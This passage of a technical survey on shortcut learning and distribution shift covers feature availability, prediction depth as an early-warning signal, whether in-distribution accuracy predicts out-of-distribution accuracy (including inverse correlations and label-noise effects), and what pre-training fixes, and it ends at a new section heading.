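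The assumption of little spread matters, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* for linear networks trained on clustered data, where the shortcut comes from one cluster being much larger than another. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, training with squared error gives each cluster's direction a weight of π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With two equal classes and a 95% correlation, each class has a majority cluster with 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster with 2.5%. If σ² is 0.001, their weights are 0.998 and 0.962, so the imbalance hardly matters. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so the majority's direction has 13 times the influence. Linear networks can therefore favour a shortcut because it is common,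 even though they show little bias towards one that is merely large.

Hermann and colleagues then tested photographs by resampling Waterbirds so that the bird's predictivity stayed at 99% while the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much more than it would for the best classifier, so the background must also have been more available than the bird. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on mismatched images. A developer can therefore reduce reliance on a background without changing how often it agrees with the label.

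### Forecasts made before training

The researchers could set the size of the circle, the square and the white patch, but a developer has to estimate a real feature's availability. One way is to examine the network before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) passed images of shapes in ten forms, ten colours and ten textures through networks with random starting weights. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to recover each feature from the activations, the values that a layer outputs. Colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. The order was the same in networks trained on images where two features both predicted the label perfectly: colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. This held for both AlexNet and ResNet-50, two image networks of different designs. However, the experiment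 covered only three features and two pairings, and it measured what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses to answer.

In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested which of two features networks use. Each input had 32 binary values. Half carried an easy feature that a linear classifier can read, and the other half carried a hard feature that requires combining values nonlinearly. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout, while the easy feature's rate varied. Networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but they relied on the easy one by the time it agreed with the label 80% of the time. Again, the easy feature was easier to decode before training. The networks had only 256 training examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

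These forecasts apply to the exact starting weights. Developers often start from a network already trained on other data, which can reverse the forecast. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats when most cats were dark and most dogs were light. Starting from random weights, the network relied on colour. With the same correlation in the training data, a network that started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animals themselves.

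A language model's starting weights usually come from pre-training on large amounts of text, and developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a specific task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether the pre-trained representation predicts which features a fine-tuned model will use. They started from a known failure of BERT, a 2018 language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words are the same. In 90% of the fine-tuning pairs with this kind of overlap, one sentence did follow from the other. Yet other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, so the better feature was present but the fine-tuned model did not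 use it.

Lovering and colleagues measured a feature's extractability by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate the feature's value for every example to somebody who already has the inputs. In practice, they trained a classifier to detect the feature on a growing portion of the data and added up the cost of its errors on each new block. A classifier learns an extractable feature quickly, so the total is small. They called the feature that really determines the label the target feature, which corresponds to a core feature, and compared it with the spurious one by the ratio

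relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract.

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers and a small network with no pre-training. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to describe. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1 (0.29 kilobits), the network learned it perfectly even though only 0.1% of training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was that the first and last numbers match (398 kilobits), the network still made errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

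The main experiment used English sentences that a model had to sort into grammatical and ungrammatical. Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features. The target was always a grammatical rule, such as agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was something superficial such as sentence length or tense. Each training set began with 2,000 examples in which the two features always occurred together or not at all. The researchers then introduced counterexamples, which had the spurious feature without the target, at seven rates from 0% to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model scored almost perfectly, and calculated the rank correlation between that rate and relative extractability:

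| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The negative sign means that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easier to extract. In pairs where the target feature was clearly easier to extract than the spurious one, T5 learned the rule with no counterexamples. In those cases the training data did not distinguish the two features, as in the Dominoes set with clothing and planes.

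So a developer can combine extractability with the rate of counterexamples to predict roughly which fine-tuned models will go wrong. The correlations are moderate to strong, but they only rank the feature pairs and don't give an error rate for any of them. The result for GloVe was weak partly because that model could learn the target feature in isolation for only 11 of the 20 pairs. The sentences came from templates and all concerned grammar. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. The measurement requires somebody to name both features in advance and supply examples that have one without the other.

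### Prediction depth

A developer who doesn't know which spurious feature to look for needs a signal that doesn't require naming it. Murali and colleagues used prediction depth, which Robert Baldock and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a measure of how hard an individual example is for a network. To calculate it:

1. Pass a sample of training images through the network and save the activations at every layer, together with the labels.
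2. Pass the image of interest through the network. At each layer, find the saved images with the most similar activations (Murali and colleagues used 29) and let their labels vote.
3. Find the earliest layer after which the vote never changes. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

Here is an invented example with a six-layer network that sorts cows from birds, trained mostly on cows on grass and birds on water:

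| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow | cow | cow | 1 |
| Cow in fog | bird | cow | bird | cow | cow | cow | 4 |
| Cow on a beach | bird | bird | bird | bird | cow | cow | 5 |

The cow on grass has a depth of 1 because the first layer responds to colour and texture, which already separate most cows from most birds. Early in training, the vote is often nearly tied. Murali and colleagues treat a vote between 40% and 60% as invalid and leave the depth undefined if any of the last three layers has an invalid vote.

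A developer then plots the depths of many images. If most are in the first layers of a network whose task should be difficult, an easy feature probably reveals the label. In one test, Murali and colleagues trained a network on images of ten Japanese characters, with a white patch whose position depended on the character. The mean depth was 1.06, against 5.25 for a network trained without patches. On the original images, the network trained with patches scored about 8%, which is worse than guessing, and the one trained without them scored about 98%.

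They found similar early peaks in medical data. In the two-source pneumonia X-rays from Puli and colleagues' experiments and in a two-source COVID-19 set, most images settled within the first four layers of a 121-layer network. The harder test was detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays from a single source. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible in the image, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. The depths were less concentrated in this test but still peaked in the early layers. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for sick patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. Sick patients with drains may also differ in other ways, so the tube may not explain the entire gap.

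Prediction depth is related to usable information, a measure of how much a particular kind of model can learn about the label from the input. The mutual information used to measure correlation strength ignores this limit. Encrypting every image would leave the mutual information between image and label unchanged, but an ordinary image network could no longer use any of it. For one example, usable information is

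log₂(probability of the right label, given the input) − log₂(probability of the right label, without the input)

If two labels are equally common, a model without the input gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after seeing the input, the usable information is log₂ 0.95 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.93 bits. If that probability is only 0.6, the usable information is about 0.26 bits.

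Murali and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if one dataset's images settle in much earlier layers of a network than another's, the first dataset has more usable information for that kind of network. Their measurements fit this: mean depth was 53 layers when all the sick patients had a drain and 75 when none did, and the average uncertainty left after seeing the image was 0.117 and 0.232, respectively. One assumption is a wide gap between the two datasets' depths, so the proof doesn't cover close cases such as the last row of the Dominoes table, where runs with different starting weights ended differently.

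### Warnings in the first two epochs

Murali and colleagues claim that the early-layer peaks of harmful features appear within two epochs (passes through the training data), because a network's early layers finish learning before its later ones. In the collapsed-lung network, the peaks at layers 4 and 40 were present after the first epoch and hardly changed, while the peak at layer 88 grew throughout training. In their other datasets with spurious features, the early-layer peak was visible by the second epoch. The usual accuracy and AUC curves did not reveal the problem. If this holds generally, a developer could stop a bad run after a small part of the training.

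The evidence mostly shows that the method detects problems the researchers already knew about. They included some comparisons without the spurious feature. In one, they trained on equal numbers of cows and birds on grass and on water, and the depths moved to later layers. But they did not run the method on a large collection of datasets while blind to which ones contained harmful features, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

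False alarms seem likely, because a network may not end up relying on the features it learns first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network on a form of Colored MNIST. They define a core feature as one that always predicts the label correctly, which digit shape does not do in the version with 25% of labels flipped. The network learned colour quickly, and digit shape became dominant only later. An alarm in the first epochs would have correctly detected the use of colour but wrongly predicted that the finished model would rely on it. They also found that adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, while smaller batches (fewer examples per update) reduced it. Whether an early forecast holds therefore also depends on the rest of the training run.

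The opposite error, a missed shortcut, appeared when Lim and colleagues tested their own measure of availability. The measure uses the neural tangent kernel K, a table that shows, for each pair of training examples, how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. For a set of labels g, written as a list of +1s and −1s,

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

This measure is high when examples with the same label in g push each other's outputs in the same direction, so the network learns g quickly. Lim and colleagues compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which describe what the network learned. In Waterbirds, an image gets the shortcut label "waterbird" only if it shows a waterbird on water.

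After 1,000 updates of ordinary training, shortcut labels were more available than true labels by 0.098 on Colored MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.013 over five runs. The differences were 0.020 ± 0.016 on CelebA and 0.015 ± 0.045 on Waterbirds, so the Waterbirds result is well within the variation between runs. The shortcut labels came from inspecting the trained network's predictions on each group of test images, so in this form the measure can explain a failure only after somebody has found it.

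Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. At first it called every bird a landbird, the majority answer, and it learned to use the background only later. The availability of the background label stayed below that of the true label throughout, yet the network's final predictions were closer to the background label. Always answering "landbird" was itself an early shortcut, and it hid the later shortcut of using the background. Murali and colleagues also assume that a network learns harmful features first, and that assumption failed in this test, although the test doesn't evaluate prediction depth directly.

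Looking only at early layers is also risky. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on data with a spurious correlation and the others on clean data, then measured how much each block contributed to the extra errors on clean test images. No single block accounted for all the extra errors. Earlier blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, while later blocks mostly lost the use of the core feature.

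The blocks that encoded the spurious feature varied with the data and the network. When the feature was a digit watermark on small photographs, the second and third blocks of DeiT, a transformer network, each contributed about 40% of the encoding. For the link between sex and hair colour in CelebA, the fifth of the six blocks contributed between 59% and 65% in all four networks. Recognising a person's sex probably takes more processing than recognising a watermark. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured contributions to error, not prediction depth, and the networks in these comparisons were fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. Still, a monitor that looks for a peak in the first layers could easily miss a shortcut like the one in CelebA.

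Their results also show why finding a feature inside a network isn't enough to tell whether the network uses it. Across the datasets and networks with the strongest correlation, training only the final block on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors. The other blocks, which had learned from the skewed data, still contained most of what the network needed to classify by the core feature.

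### What a person still has to judge

An early peak shows that the images contain an easy feature, but that feature can be legitimate. Handwritten digits, for example, have a mean depth of 2.2, and the shape of a digit is not a shortcut. Murali and colleagues found the X-ray peaks suspicious because radiologists find pneumonia and collapsed lungs hard to diagnose. Judging whether a peak is suspicious therefore requires knowing roughly how hard the task should be, and for a new task nobody may know.

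Next, somebody has to identify the feature. Murali and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a layer's output. For pneumonia and COVID-19, the maps highlighted regions outside the lungs, but a reader has to know that both diseases mainly affect the lungs to see the problem. Heat maps also work best for features that have a location. They would reveal little about a tint that covers the whole picture, like the one Nagarajan and colleagues applied to photographs of cats and dogs.

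Judging whether a model can safely use a correlated feature also requires knowing the model's intended use. A hospital that wants to detect collapsed lungs before treatment can't rely on chest drains, because they are part of the treatment, but software that only sorts an archive of past cases might lose little by using them.

Finally, someone has to measure how much relying on the feature hurts the network's performance. Murali and colleagues saw early peaks in the cow and bird task and in the dog and lizard task, but they had to test on images with the backgrounds reversed to learn that accuracy on them was 59.9% and 63.9%, respectively. For collapsed lungs, the collection had no labels for chest drains, so they worked with radiologists to list the terms that reports use for drains, searched another hospital's reports for those terms, and trained a second network to find the drains. Only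 then could they measure the drop in AUC from 0.94 to 0.74.

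## Does accuracy on held-out data predict accuracy under new conditions?

Held-out accuracy is often a good guide to which of several image classifiers will do best under new conditions. Predicting how much accuracy a model will lose also requires labelling some data from the new conditions and fitting a line to the results of many models. The ranking can also fail under some shifts. On several datasets, the models with the best held-out accuracy did worse under the new conditions than models with lower held-out accuracy.

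### Accuracy on the line

Learning theory gives little reason to expect a regular relation. Its usual guarantees limit only the difference between the two accuracies:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d

Here d measures how far apart the two data sources are. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the new data.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much tighter pattern. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested each one on held-out data from the first (ID) and on the second (OOD), and plotted each model's two accuracies as a point. Their more than 3,000 models ranged from nearest neighbours, an old method that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, to modern image networks. For most pairs, the points lay close to a single rising line. The line ran below the diagonal,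 so models were less accurate on the new data, but ID accuracy predicted the size of the loss. In this table, R² is the share of the variation in models' OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A re-creation of the test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
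| CIFAR-10 photographs | Test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet photographs | A re-creation of the test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, pre-trained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues found that the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under new conditions stayed the same when they changed a model's size or training settings, stopped training early, or trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. These changes moved models along the line. A developer who collects more data from the same source can therefore expect higher accuracy under new conditions, but the relation between the two accuracies will probably not change.

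### The probit scale and effective robustness

The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy to its probit, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. If Φ is the function that turns a point on the curve into an area, the line is

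Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

Accuracy can't go above 100%, so the relation between two raw accuracies has to bend as both approach that limit. The probit has no upper limit, and it stretches the scale near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 60.7%. The effect is easy to see for a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5:

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit − 0.5 | Predicted OOD accuracy | Points lost |
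|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 51.0% | 19.0 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87.4% | 7.6 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 96.6% | 2.4 |

A straight line through the raw accuracies in the first two rows predicts about 80% for the model in the last row, which is 16 points too low.

Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy predicted by the line fitted to ordinary models trained only on ID data. In this example, a model with 90% ID accuracy should reach 78.3% on the new data. If it reaches 83%, it has 4.7 points of effective robustness. A model with 95% ID accuracy and 87.4% OOD accuracy has no effective robustness, although it is the better model to deploy. The measure helps show whether a training method changes how models respond to a shift, but a developer choosing between finished models needs their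 OOD accuracy.

Some researchers divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy instead. Along the line above, this ratio rises from 0.87 at 90% ID accuracy to 0.98 at 99%, so any gain in ID accuracy looks like a gain in robustness. The choice of measure can reverse a finding. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), the correlation between robustness and training progress was +0.978 when robustness was measured by the ratio and −0.562 when it was measured by distance from a fitted line. The networks, which were trained to copy other networks, gained OOD accuracy as training went on, but more slowly than their ID gains predicted.

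A family of models can also have its own line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which learn what the inputs of each class look like and choose the class that best fits an input. On some shifted datasets, the generative classifiers were more accurate on both held-out and shifted data and lay on the same line as the ordinary ones. On others, they lay above that line, with the same or lower held-out accuracy. In those cases, a developer who chose between the two families by held-out accuracy could have rejected the more robust one.

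### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of the data. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The probit of the classifier's accuracy equals the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread.

A shift then does three things to the clouds. It multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and it displaces the centres in a random direction. The first two changes multiply every classifier's ratio by α/γ, so all classifiers fall on a line with that slope. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy drops to 81.5%. The displacement hardly matters, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction that any particular classifier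 uses. The theorem limits its effect to

(β / γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

on the probit scale, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here β is the size of the displacement, σ the original spread and d the number of dimensions. If β is 0.5 and γ and σ are 1, the limit at 95% probability is 0.14 in 100 dimensions and 0.004 in 100,000.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, though nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in simulations. Its line has no intercept, so it can't reproduce the example with an intercept of −0.5. But the theorem assumes that the clouds keep their shape and that the direction of the displacement doesn't depend on the classifiers, and these assumptions help to show when a line should fail.

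Miller and colleagues used noise to test the assumption about shape. Adding independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test photographs changes the shape of the data, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph normally resemble each other. With this noise, the line fitted poorly (R² = 0.44). When they added noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. The theory does not fully explain results on corrupted images, since a line fitted better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 under the same kinds of corruption.

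The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the WILDS task of detecting tumours in slides from an unfamiliar hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it, but starting from ImageNet weights did not strengthen the correlation. One possible reason for the spread is that many images come from the same slide and look alike, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than images. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10, making the test images more alike increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than making the training images more alike.

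### When better held-out accuracy goes with worse results

A scattered plot makes held-out accuracy uninformative, but a falling line makes it misleading. Colored MNIST shows how a falling line can arise. Following colour gives 90% accuracy on training-like data and 10% after the colours reverse, and following shape gives 75% on both. Suppose that a set of models differ only in the share s of images on which they follow colour. Then

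ID accuracy = 75% + 15s points

OOD accuracy = 75% − 65s points

Each extra point of ID accuracy lowers accuracy after the reversal by 4.3 points. Real models also differ in general skill, such as how well they recognise blurred digits, and more skill raises both accuracies. Whether a plot rises or falls therefore depends on whether the models in it differ more in skill or in how much they rely on the correlation that reverses.

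In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found patterns in Camelyon17 where accuracy under new conditions fell as accuracy on held-out data rose. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starts and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten epochs. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained 24,000 classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each set to use different features.

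For nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary classifiers with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. This pattern was hard to see without the diverse classifiers, because the ordinary ones covered a narrow range of ID accuracies. With the diverse classifiers included, accuracy at the new hospital rose with ID accuracy up to a point, after which further training for ID accuracy lowered it.

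Teney and colleagues then showed how a study can miss the falling patterns. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot. A vertical line replaced the falling patterns, with nearly equal ID accuracies and widely different OOD accuracies. Fixing the number of epochs had removed most of the variation in ID accuracy, and pooling the networks had mixed groups with different overall levels of accuracy.

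Researchers who keep only the version of each model with the best in-distribution (ID) accuracy discard the versions that gave up some ID accuracy for better out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They may then conclude that no such trade-off exists. Teney and colleagues criticise one benchmark study on these grounds. Its researchers tuned every method for ID accuracy, which left all of them between 98% and 99%, and then reported that ID and OOD accuracy were unrelated.

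Like Camelyon17, four of five further datasets showed inverse patterns. In one, a small language model sorted research abstracts into 172 categories, and the OOD abstracts came from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy served as the OOD measure. In both, the epoch with the best ID accuracy was often not the one with the best OOD accuracy, so stopping training at the highest held-out accuracy often lost some robustness. Other researchers have found reversals within subsets of ordinary test sets.

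Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Mild shifts, such as a re-created test set, give a rising line. As shifts get larger, the points form a vertical line or a scatter, and then a falling line. After an extreme shift, no model does well and the line is flat. They call this ordering informal and say it is hard to estimate how common falling lines are. They also applied the diversity penalty only to the last layer of frozen networks. Still, a developer can't tell in advance which pattern a deployment will follow, so held-out accuracy alone doesn't justify assuming a rising line.

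### Memorised label errors

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions that make higher ID accuracy go with lower OOD accuracy. They changed a chosen share of the training labels in Colored MNIST to wrong ones, then trained networks of different widths until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy when 0% or 15% of the training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when 20% or 25% were wrong.

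The reversal affected OOD accuracy less than the wrong labels did. With 25% of the labels wrong, OOD accuracy was roughly 41% to 44% for all the networks, so choosing the worst network instead of the best lowered it by about three points. Without wrong labels, OOD accuracy was roughly 85% to 88%.

A second experiment by Sanyal and colleagues separated the causes. They built a set of satellite images in which 90% of the training images followed a fixed pairing between region and label, and introduced wrong labels with a probability of 0.5. They fine-tuned nearly 400 networks and tested them on images from later years. ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated when the networks had fully memorised the noisy labels. When they had not, for example because training ended early, the correlation was positive but weaker than with clean labels. With clean labels and an equally strong link between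 region and label, the correlation was still positive, so the spurious correlation alone did not cause a reversal. With wrong labels but no such link, the two accuracies had almost no relation. Few datasets have wrong labels on half of their examples, so the experiment is better evidence about what causes a reversal than about how often one happens.

A network can't use the core feature to fit a wrong label. If someone labels a clear picture of a 3 as "5 to 9", the network can fit that label only by using some incidental detail of the picture. The more wrong labels a network memorises, the more weight it puts on such details.

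Sanyal and colleagues proved a result about linear classifiers in a setting where core features alone could separate the classes and the shift changes only irrelevant features. Three conditions are then enough to guarantee a high error rate on the new data:

1. The classifier gives every irrelevant feature it uses a weight of at least some minimum size.
2. On average, the shift pushes those features in the direction that works against the classifier's weights.
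3. The classifier's scores for the examples are small enough for the combined push to overturn them.

The minimum error rate guaranteed by the theorem grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. Suppose each has a weight of 1, the shift moves each by 0.25 against the classifier on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and no example scores above 10. The error rate is then at least 22% with 50 irrelevant features and at least 98.9% with 100.

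The main weakness is the condition on the shift's direction. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues chose a shift that, on average, pushed against each weight of the classifier they had just trained, whereas Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes that the shift does not depend on the classifier. When Sanyal and colleagues made the shift nearly perpendicular to the weights, accuracy on held-out data and accuracy under the shift rose together again. They consider an exactly perpendicular shift very unlikely. A reversed spurious correlation does push against what a model has learned, but a new camera or a new hospital may not.

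Only one of the 300 features in the simulation was useful. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because they contained more errors to memorise. With clean labels, larger training sets raised both. A developer who added data and tracked only held-out accuracy would see steady improvement in either case.

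### Evidence from tables

Most of the evidence so far comes from images. Tabular data about people more often omits variables that affect the outcome, so there is less reason to expect a linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Even so, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a correlation of 0.81 between the two across 15 tasks and 19 types of model. ID accuracy and the change in label frequencies together accounted for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

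These figures pool different tasks. Accuracy on both kinds of data tends to be high for easy tasks and low for hard ones, so the two can rise together across tasks even if held-out accuracy doesn't rank the models correctly within any single task. The second predictor also requires knowing how common each label is in the new data, which a developer often doesn't know before deployment.

The size of the drop in performance varies a lot between tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models pre-trained for tables on three datasets, and every model did worse on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data in all three. The drop was largest for predicting childhood lead exposure after a socioeconomic shift and smallest for predicting voting after a geographic one. Mitra had the largest drop of any model on two of the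 datasets.

A high R² can also be an artefact of models that collapse, meaning that they give everyone the same answer. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained 934 model configurations on census records from California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on five other places. They trained each configuration five times, once on the raw table and once on embeddings from each of four language models. Embeddings are lists of numbers, here produced from a written version of each record. Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed. In one combination of model family and language model, 61.58% of configurations collapsed in both California and Puerto Rico.

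The collapsed models all have the same ID accuracy and the same OOD accuracy, which are the shares of people with the most common answer in each place. They therefore sit at a single point in the plot, and a line through this point and the remaining models can fit well. Suppose 60 of 100 models sit at one point, and the other 40 scatter around a second point. On each axis, the second point is 10 percentage points away and the scatter has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, with no relation between the 40 models' ID and OOD accuracies. R² is then about 0.76 for all 100 models but about 0 for the 40 working models.

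In Puerto Rico, where most people in the data earn less than $50,000, the collapsed models were also among the most accurate. Mattioli and colleagues found that using the F1 score, which accounts for how well a model finds the members of each class, partly solved the problem but still gave misleading correlations. In one case they found, models trained on the raw table lay on a line but models trained on embeddings of the same table did not, so a developer who changes how the data enter the model can't assume that the earlier linear relationship still holds.

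### What pre-training repairs

Pre-training often improves accuracy on both ID and OOD data, but it doesn't always lift models above the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images lay on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On camera-trap images, pre-trained networks followed a different line. Networks trained only on ImageNet, then tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, lay closer to the diagonal. This suggests that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from training on the ID data, and the rest from the new test photographs being harder.

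Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give the rule of thumb that pre-training adds effective robustness when the problem is unfamiliar inputs but not when it is biased training data. They first proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Training to completion determines the classifier's weights in the directions in which the training data vary, whatever the starting weights were, and leaves the weights in all other directions unchanged.

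If a training set contains only daytime photographs, pre-training can determine how the model handles night. But if it contains cows on grass and a few cows on sand, the training data determine how much the model relies on grass. Training of real networks usually stops before it is complete, so their starting weights may matter more than the theorem implies.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four altered versions of ImageNet. Two introduced no new kinds of image at test time. In one, a colour tint was correlated with the label in training but not in the test, and in the other, class frequencies changed. Pre-trained networks had close to zero effective robustness on both. In the remaining two, the test images had tints absent from training or were upside down, and pre-trained networks scored well above the line.

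Natural shifts gave a similar result. The paper fitted a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy under shift for 78 networks trained from scratch, then compared 55 pre-trained networks with it. On sketches of ImageNet's classes, some pre-trained networks were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, which looks much like the original, the best was only 1.80 points above it, although the largest network had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned images.

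These results are consistent with those of Lim and colleagues, whose ImageNet-trained network relied less on fur colour than one trained from scratch. Effective robustness measures distance from the line, so a pre-trained network can improve on both kinds of data and still score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite work on language models that credits pre-training with helping models learn from the few training examples that break a spurious correlation.

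Biased data therefore need a separate remedy, and a small set of edited images can be enough. To classify hair colour in CelebA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited photographs so that each person appeared both with and without blond hair, then fine-tuned a pre-trained network on only 64 of these images, all of women. This network had high accuracy and high effective robustness, while the same pre-trained network fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch needed many more of the edited images to reach similar accuracy, probably because they had never been trained on men's faces.

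### How many models, and how varied

Any two points lie on a line, so a handful of models can't show that the relation between held-out and OOD accuracy is linear. Miller and colleagues fit each line in their main results to between 39 and 1,060 models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which estimates the line without OOD labels, found that fewer than 15 models often sufficed when the relation held, and that adding models did not always reduce the error. Neither paper gives a minimum number of models for proving that the relation holds under a new shift.

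The spread of the models' accuracies matters at least as much as the number of models. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* used 24 networks with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, and acknowledges that this range was too narrow to determine the line. The range spans 0.31 on the probit scale, while a range from 50% to 95% would span 1.64, more than five times as much. The uncertainty in a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the models and to the square root of their number, so the narrow set would need nearly 30 times as many models as the wide one to estimate the slope equally well.

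A wide spread of accuracies raises R² without making the line any better at separating similar models. If the probits of OOD accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.5 and R² is 0.99, a typical model still lies 0.05 from the line, or 1.5 percentage points at about 78% accuracy. The line can separate a model with 90% ID accuracy from one with 80%, but it can't reliably rank two models half a point apart.

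The models should also differ in more than their architecture. Teney and colleagues note that different architectures often learn similar things, and they found OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose when they varied the number of epochs and added the diversity penalty. A reasonable check would include several random seeds, versions saved at different stages of training, and some models trained to use different features, with a separate plot for each starting network. It should leave out models that give every input the same answer and should not preselect models by ID accuracy.

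Even a well-supported line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under new conditions applies only to the shift it was fitted to. To fit the line, a developer needs labelled data from the new conditions, and can already use those data to measure the accuracy of every model in the plot. The line saves work only for later models of the same kind facing the same shift. A hospital that has fitted a line for slides from one neighbouring hospital would have to label slides from the next one before relying on the line there.

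## Do the standard benchmarks contain the failures they are meant to detect?

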